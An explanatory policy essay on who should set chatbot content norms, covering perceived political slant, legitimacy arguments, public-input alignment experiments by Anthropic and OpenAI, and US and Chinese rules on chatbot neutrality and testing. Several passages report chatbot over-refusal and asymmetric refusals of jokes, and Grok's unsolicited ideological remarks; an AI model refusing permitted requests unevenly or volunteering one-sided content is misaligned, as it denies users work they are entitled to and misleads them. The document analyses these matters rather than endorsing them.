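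Democrats and Republicans largely agree on how chatbots lean. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports a survey in which 10,007 people made 180,126 judgements of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Members of both parties thought that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

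Audits that grade political lean rely on a researcher's or a model's definition of neutrality, whereas this survey left the judgement to ordinary people. However, they agreed only about what the models do. They may still disagree about what the models should do, since a Democrat can recognise that an answer leans left and also think it is correct.

There is also some sign that people agree on what models should do. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant, especially Republicans, and reported being more satisfied. A rule that chatbots should be neutral about politics by default might therefore be fairly popular, though it might lose support once someone has to apply it to a particular question.

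A rule against crude anti-Black posts would also probably win almost any fair vote in the United States, so a company that adopts one decides very little on anyone else's behalf. The company can't count on the same agreement if it bans affectionate jokes about the user's own family, or decides how many pictures of doctors should show each ethnic group.

### By what right

Disagreement about content norms doesn't by itself mean that an AI company has no right to set them. Newspapers and comedy clubs set their own standards, and few people think they need a public mandate to do so. Anyone who argues that AI companies lack this right has to explain how a chatbot differs from a newspaper or a comedy club.

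*A Matter of Principle?* (2025), by Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, argues that developers should align AI with principles that come from a fair process. Developers often aim to make a model follow its user's intentions, or to make it helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling object that these goals give too little guidance when a system serves many people in different settings. They also think the usual justification for these goals is the wrong kind, because it doesn't address the people the system affects, who disagree about what is valuable.

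This develops Gabriel's 2020 claim that the task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral differences, rather than the true principles. For ethnic jokes, a developer would need a rule that the comedian and the target of the joke could both accept as fairly made, but wouldn't have to work out whether the joke is really wrong.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, explains the difference from a comedy club in terms of power. Abiri thinks AI systems govern people because they already rank what people say, filter job applicants and withhold information. Even if a system pursues the right objectives, which is the aim of alignment, it is legitimate only if whoever set them had the right to do so. Social media companies made it far easier for people to speak in public, but people still asked why a handful of firms should make the rules. Meta, the owner of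 Facebook, responded by creating an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions and gives reasons. Abiri thinks such a board can make moderation fairer but can't justify Meta's power to make the rules.

Abiri argues that institutions the public already recognises should make the important rules, give reasons in familiar terms and offer a real chance of appeal. Abiri defines power as legitimate if the people subject to it widely think it is rightful. One difficulty with this definition is that a company could become legitimate through good publicity, without deserving it.

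Abiri considers the question of who has standing to settle content norms important but separate from alignment, a use of the word close to Christiano's. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* treats the question as part of alignment. It argues that a system can have well-specified objectives, be open to inspection and still be misaligned because it serves some people at the expense of others. A chatbot might be misaligned in this way if it tells its users jokes they love about a minority that hardly uses it. Abiri would call this a problem of legitimacy rather than alignment, but both accounts imply that the company should give the minority a way to challenge the rule that allows the jokes.

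### Choosing a fair process

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, raise what they call the bootstrapping problem. Any fair process needs rules, such as counting every vote equally or excluding nobody from the discussion, but those rules are themselves moral claims that some of the people affected might reasonably reject. For example, if a company gives each of its users one vote, a few large countries will decide what everybody's chatbot may joke about. If it gives each country one vote, people in small countries will each have far more influence. Voting on which system to use would raise the same problem, because that vote would also need rules.

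This objection is serious for anyone who hopes that a process can avoid value judgements entirely, but less so if the aim is to reduce disagreement. People who will never agree about ethnic jokes may still agree that votes should count equally, and democracies function although their citizens never unanimously chose the electoral system. Steingrüber and Baum themselves don't regard the objection as decisive.

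They also worry that people with very different values will agree on too little to guide a chatbot. Someone will have to add further rules, and those will again impose values on people who reject them.

A fair process can also produce a bad result. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, points out that a discriminatory policy might have strong public support, which wouldn't make it just. A fair vote could allow demeaning jokes about a very small minority, for example. Defenders of fair processes could say that some outcomes are unacceptable whatever the vote, but then they would have to say which ones, relying on a moral view that didn't come from the process.

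The alternative is to defer to experts in ethics. Steingrüber and Baum think experts may have a respectable way to handle their own uncertainty, which is to give each moral theory a weight and choose the option that scores best overall. They suspect neither experts nor the public will be enough alone, and suggest combining the two.

Steingrüber and Baum also argue that training methods don't determine who should choose the norms. Philosophers or the public could write the principles for a method like Constitutional AI or supply the ratings for a reward model. They are responding to Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, whose argument MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarises as the claim that these methods lack political legitimacy when people reasonably disagree. Steingrüber and Baum are right that the methods can take input from anyone. But a method can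 also change which option wins, as the Borda count does, so choosing raters fairly doesn't guarantee a fair result.

### Leaving the choice to customers

Christiano's alternative is to let customers choose among competing products within legal limits, which requires no collective decision about most norms. He told one critic that people who don't share your values can still make products you like, which is how most markets work.

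Steingrüber and Baum give this approach some philosophical support. They think the most promising argument for democratic control is that a company may be coercing its users by restricting what they can do. But a restriction is coercive only if the user can't easily go elsewhere. An AI assistant that refuses to buy meat is no more coercive than a vegan supermarket, unless that assistant has become the standard way to shop. This explains why comedy clubs don't need a mandate. Someone whose chatbot refuses to tell a joke can try another chatbot or make one up, so the coercion argument is weak for most norms about offence.

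The objection to companies settling content norms would be stronger if all the chatbots refused the same requests. A reader of Christiano's 2022 post feared that a few companies could all teach their AI the same ideology, and compared the result to the cultural power that universities, newspapers and social media have today, but much more concentrated. Competition might keep the companies' prices down without making them offer different politics. Christiano agreed that there would probably be few very large training runs. But he thought that it would be illegal for companies to collude in imposing an ideology their customers didn't want, and that doing so would make them an obvious political target. He considered it more likely to happen as a move by the dominant side in a wider political conflict.

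The reader could have a point even if the companies don't collude. The slant survey covered models from eight companies, and people thought nearly all of them leaned the same way on most questions. Perhaps the companies use similar training text or hire similar raters. In 2025, customers apparently had much less choice of politics than of suppliers. They could get more political choice by telling a model to be neutral, as the researchers did, if the company let them.

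Andrew Hall, who worked on the survey, writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that technology executives are in effect left to decide how their models lean. He thinks this could lead either to healthy competition or to a media system that billionaires control.

Competition also does little for people who aren't customers. A user who dislikes a cautious chatbot can switch to another, but this doesn't help the people a crude chatbot jokes about, because they weren't using it. They have to complain to the company or to lawmakers instead. So competition is much better at reducing over-refusal than at reducing the harm that norms on offence are meant to prevent.

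### Asking the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let about 1,000 Americans write principles for a chatbot, an experiment described in *Collective Constitutional AI*. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them through Polis, an online tool that finds statements with support across groups that otherwise disagree.

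The public's list overlapped with Anthropic's by about half, but put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one model on each list. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model was less biased on a standard test covering nine social characteristics, such as race and disability.

Before the votes could be used for training, researchers had to merge similar statements and rewrite them as instructions for choosing between two answers. They also left out statements that divided the participants, including one that put the common good ahead of individual rights and one that did the reverse. This is a sensible way to find common ground, but it means the public hasn't decided how the model will handle the most political questions.

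In February 2025, OpenAI mentioned pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. In August it published *Collective alignment* (2025), which reports on about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Model Spec, each person ranked four possible responses to each of between five and 20 prompts and explained the rankings.

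OpenAI compared these rankings with its written rules by having a reasoning model read the Model Spec and rank the same responses. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because the ranking model might have agreed with people fairly often without being given the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had earlier been trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it applied the rules. A simple check would be to have the same model rank the responses without the rules and see how far agreement fell.

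OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed rules in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranking model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that people would want the chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read millions of responses, so expanding the process would require more automation.

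OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally and adopted a change about political content for broad audiences. It did not adopt proposals to allow erotica or political content tailored to particular groups. It had a reasonable argument about the tailored political content, because participants had considered each prompt in isolation, without necessarily thinking about wider social effects. A persuasive message to one kind of voter can look harmless alone, but a million such messages could affect an election. Still, the company kept the final say on some of the norms where the public disagreed with it most.

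Technical choices affected the outcome. OpenAI's staff picked the prompts, and a different ranking model could have found different disagreements and led to different proposals. OpenAI never asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. The company lists this as a limitation of the study, along with the risk that such a heavily automated process may not seem legitimate. OpenAI's experiment changed only the written rules, whereas Anthropic trained a model on the public's list.

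OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, says the company is still investing in collective alignment. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes learning principles from people's reasons and values as well as their preferences. That could help with training, since models seem to generalise better from examples that include reasons. It would also show when people support the same rule for different reasons, which a vote can hide.

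## What happens when governments write content norms into rules

OpenAI consulted the public about its chatbot's behaviour, then decided for itself which views to adopt. Governments have a legal authority that companies lack, and both the United States and China now have rules about what chatbots may say. These rules settle who chooses the content norms, but officials still have to describe what they want precisely enough for a company to follow and an inspector to check.

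### The order against "woke AI"

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), in July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles", but it doesn't cover models that companies sell to other customers.

The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, "ideological neutrality", models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must also not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily find out about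 them.

Trump gave three examples of the problem. One model made pictures that changed the race or sex of the Pope, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers, which matches Gemini's failure in 2024. Another refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for people of other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" anyone, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

The historical pictures clearly break the first principle, because they were inaccurate. It is harder to say whether they break the ban on intentional encoding. Google deliberately tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but it didn't intend Gemini to show Black Vikings.

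The word "intentionally" causes the same difficulty for jokes. GPT-4o refused a White speaker's jokes about Black people much more often than a Black speaker's jokes about White people. If OpenAI had told its raters to treat those jokes differently, it would have encoded a judgment intentionally. If the gap came from the raters' own habits or from the training text, nobody encoded it intentionally, although users would get the same refusals. The ban therefore covers a developer's choices more clearly than it covers bias learned from data. An agency could still object that a model with a learned bias isn't "neutral", but "manipulate" also suggests intent.

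Trump's description of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", which presumably rules out showing every group equally often in pictures of doctors. But image models tend to exaggerate existing disparities, so a developer who wanted the pictures to match the real workforce would also have to adjust them. The first principle seems to favour this adjustment, but the description of DEI seems to count against it.

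The exception for judgments that users can find out about is generous. The order told the White House's budget office to let vendors qualify by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. OpenAI already publishes its rule against hateful content, so it could presumably keep the rule even if an official thought it ideological. Read this way, the order mainly stops companies from hiding their norms. But the exception applies only to the ban on encoding judgments, so an official could still reject a model as not neutral, however open its maker had been.

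### Documents instead of definitions

The budget office, formally the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued its instructions in December 2025 as memorandum M-26-04, signed by its director, Russell Vought. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to ask vendors of language models for at least four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses;
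- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores;
- resources for users, such as tutorials;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

None of these has to include a test for political bias. An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for system prompts, the types of output that filters block, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. Vought suggested testing "prompt pairs" on political topics, which resembles Anthropic's method of approaching each topic from opposite sides, but he set no pass mark.

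The penalties are defined more clearly than the standard vendors must meet. The OMB memo says contracts should make the requirements a condition of payment, so that an agency can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under Trump's order, the vendor then pays the cost of removing the model. The memo expires after two years, in December 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise, but the order has no expiry date.

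Vought's version of the neutrality principle leaves out "such as DEI", and he didn't otherwise define "ideological dogma". This made some sense, since the order had directed OMB to avoid being too prescriptive and to allow for technical limitations. But it left each agency to work out what neutrality means.

A May 2026 contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* requires that an AI system not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default, even unintentionally. Contractors must test for bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, and correct at their own expense any serious bias the government finds.

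This is easier to enforce than a ban on bad intentions, but nobody could follow it literally. Some people believe that astronauts never landed on the Moon, and a truthful model has to disfavour that viewpoint. The department's definitions, earlier in the same document, also repeat the order's language about intentional encoding, so its contractors have two versions of neutrality to follow.

### A clause that kept changing

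In March, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many agencies use, released its first draft of a standard clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft would have required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a system was neutral and did not favour dogmas "such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". It dropped the order's exception for judgments that users had prompted or could find out about, so contractors could no longer have complied by publishing a norm.

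The March draft also barred systems from refusing requests because of the contractor's "discretionary policies", though it didn't require anyone to retrain a model. If a federal employee asked for a demeaning joke, a chatbot that refused because of its training could presumably keep refusing, but the contractor might have had to remove a filter that blocked the same joke.

Four advocacy groups (CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC, 2026) told GSA that ideological neutrality could not be technically defined or measured. They also argued that the draft contradicted itself because it required neutrality while naming a disfavoured viewpoint.

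The first objection goes too far, because OpenAI, Anthropic and The Washington Post have all measured neutrality. The problem is that they measured different things. The second objection depends on what "DEI" covers. A model could treat supporters and opponents of diversity programmes equally. But Trump's order also counts the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI. If a model may not use those concepts at all, it can't treat their supporters and opponents equally.

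GSA published a second draft in June that dropped the mention of DEI and the ban on refusals. But it was stricter about bias, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). It required contractors to ensure neutrality, where the first draft had required only "commercial efforts" to do so. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) reports that the second draft also listed ways a contractor might embed partisan judgments, including "training data selection, fine-tuning" and system prompts.

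A duty to ensure neutrality is hard to meet with a system whose answers vary. Even if bias were as rare as OpenAI estimates it is in ChatGPT, a million responses to an agency could include dozens of biased ones.

Companies objected strongly, and GSA received more than 75 comments, as Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). Many businesses sell the government access to models they didn't build. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) explained that such contractors cannot "guarantee model neutrality". The software company Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

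The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents smaller technology companies, argued that almost every language model would violate the clause, because every developer selects training data intentionally. This seems to misread the draft, which banned intentionally embedding partisan judgments, not intentionally selecting data. A developer who leaves out some books to save computing time hasn't embedded anything partisan. The association is more convincing about contractors who build on a model with public parameters, since they can't find out what its original developer intended.

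Not everyone sympathised with the companies. In NOTUS's *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump's Proposed 'Woke' AI Ban*, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a right-wing think tank, said they "totally understand what the contract means". He suggested asking whether an AI gives the same information as a textbook. That test works for the date of a battle, but Americans also argue about what textbooks should contain. Thayer did accept that the government needed to look further into how to enforce neutrality.

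### Secret tests

GSA also wanted to test models with its own questions, which it would disclose only if it used the results against a contractor. Keeping the questions secret would prevent contractors from training a model to pass them while changing little else. But it would also leave contractors with only words like "nonpartisan" to guide them, so they couldn't tell whether their models complied.

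The repeat of The Washington Post's test showed that results can depend heavily on a test's instructions, so a contractor could pass or fail because of a word limit it did not know about.

The Association for Competitive Technology acknowledged both sides of the problem. It asked GSA to give contractors a general description of the tests when they sign, keep that description fixed, and allow reasonable time for corrections. It feared that officials might otherwise change the tests to punish a company they disliked, and cited the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, although that dispute was about permitted military and surveillance uses, not offensiveness.

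GSA issued the clause around the start of October 2026, using a procedure that let it take effect before formal rulemaking. GSA had dropped most of the language about "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on partisan judgments, as Will reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). Contractors now have to make "reasonable efforts" to have a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity when users ask for facts. But GSA kept the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", among other things, and to suspend a model at any time. If it terminates a contract for cause, the contractor's liability for removal costs is capped at 25% of the affected order.

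| Text | What it requires on neutrality | Who tests for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Neutral models, with no intentional ideological judgments unless prompted or accessible | Left to later guidance |
| OMB memo, December 2025 | The same, without naming DEI | The vendor, with results available if the agency asks |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | "Commercial efforts" to ensure neutrality; names DEI | GSA, with undisclosed questions |
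| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | No systematic favouring of any viewpoint by default | The contractor |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | Ensure neutrality, without naming DEI | GSA, disclosing its methods only for adverse action |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | No general duty; "reasonable efforts" on factual answers | GSA, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |

The word "unsolicited" fits some failures, such as Grok's remarks about "white genocide", but it fits less well when a user asks a political question and gets a one-sided answer. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, one of the groups that objected in April, told FedScoop in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant.

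GSA cut the definition of the "unbiased AI principles" from the clause, but contractors can still be asked for documents about how they test for compliance with those principles. This gave more influence to whoever writes the test questions.

The clause became mandatory on 19 October. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that GSA planned to add it to its main purchasing schedule on 6 November and then pursue formal rulemaking.

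The day after GSA's clause became mandatory, the Pentagon issued contract templates that brought the principles back. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates, one for choosing what information to request, one for inviting bids and one for the contract. Officials may adapt the wording to the purchase, but compliance with Trump's order and the OMB memo is mandatory. MeriTalk reports that the guidance gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect output. This at least lets the two sides discuss a particular output, though they still have no shared definition to judge it by.

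### Consumers and hidden norms

The US government has also considered applying a similar idea beyond its own purchases. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy on companies that steer their models' answers. According to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, the FTC thinks companies may deceive consumers by distorting a model's outputs to pursue undisclosed goals. NOTUS reports that such distortion could include training a model to correct for "historical injustices" when it answers factual questions.

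As in Trump's order, disclosure matters a lot. A company that tells users it adjusts pictures of doctors is in a much better position than one that does so secretly. But the FTC would still have to determine whether a company had steered an answer or its model had made a mistake. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* notes that the agency has no test for this. By early September, the FTC had not finalized the proposal.

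### China's question banks

China regulates chatbots offered to the public, not just those the government buys. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023 and require providers to uphold "core socialist values". The measures ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or promotes ethnic hatred. Providers must also prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex and several other characteristics, so the rules cover norms about offence as well as political censorship.

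The phrase "core socialist values" is imprecise. The official list has twelve values, including harmony, equality, patriotism and friendship. "Harmony" is no more useful than "neutrality" to an engineer deciding which jokes to allow.

The Chinese authorities made the target more precise by attaching tests to it. In February 2024, a national standards committee called TC260 published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. It lists 31 risks, of which eight concern violations of core socialist values and nine concern discrimination. Companies have to assemble banks of questions and test a sample from each:

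| Question bank | Minimum size | Result needed on the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The last bank includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, as well as subjects such as sex and health. It stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses every sensitive question, much like the safe requests in XSTest.

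These tests don't remove the specification problem. A company that writes its own questions can train a model to handle them, and users may still get a forbidden answer by rewording a request. A model could also pass every test without showing any sign of harmony or friendship, because the authorities replaced that vague ideal with a list of things to avoid and can check only for those.

Chinese regulators also had to stop short of requiring perfect accuracy, much as GSA did. An April 2023 draft of the Chinese measures required generated content to be true and accurate, but the final version asks providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy.

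### Why one norm was easier to specify

An inspector can tell from one answer whether a chatbot refused to discuss a banned subject, but has to compare answers across questions or users to judge whether it is politically neutral. Refusal also counts as success on much of the Chinese test, and a company can produce refusals with a crude filter. OpenAI's test of political bias, however, counts unjustified refusals to discuss politics as a fault, and an agency that buys a model usually wants it to answer.

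The Chinese government has an official view of what people may say about its rule, so raters only have to spot violations. An American official who wants a model to be fair to both parties has no such view to rely on, because the parties often disagree about what is fair.

Even so, the US government could write a much more precise rule than it has. It could publish sample prompt pairs, keep others secret, and announce a pass mark. If it had used Anthropic's 2025 test and required 90% for even-handedness, four of the six models would have passed and GPT-5 would have narrowly failed. Contractors would have known what standard they had to meet, but the government would have had to admit that it was choosing one meaning of neutrality, under which a model may take a side when a user asks an open question.

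### Precision and legitimacy

A precise rule can still be illegitimate. A ban on mentioning the Tiananmen Square massacre is easy to specify and fairly easy to test, but that doesn't give people who want to read about the massacre a reason to accept the ban. A list of test questions doesn't meet Abiri's conditions for legitimacy, which include public reasons and a real chance of appeal.

The American rules come closer to meeting those conditions. Voters elected Trump, and GSA rewrote its clause after two rounds of public comments. But the commenters were largely contractors and advocacy groups. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a federal employee who thinks a model is biased can report it but can't sue under the order.

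Vagueness makes this worse, because officials can decide what counts as "ideological" after seeing a model's answer. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, told NOTUS that whoever is in power might decide what counts as truthful. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who worked on AI policy for the Biden administration, thinks the ambiguity is deliberate. That is hard to prove, and GSA's decision to remove much of the disputed language is some evidence against it. But a company that fears losing a contract may change its model to suit officials whether or not they made the rules vague on purpose.

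Those changes could also reach people outside the government. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another of the groups that objected in April, told NOTUS that companies may not want to maintain separate models for consumers. A company can cheaply write a different system prompt for each customer, as xAI did for businesses, but training a second model costs much more. If a company trains a single model to satisfy federal buyers, an American purchasing rule could change what a chatbot tells users in Sweden, who have no vote in American elections.
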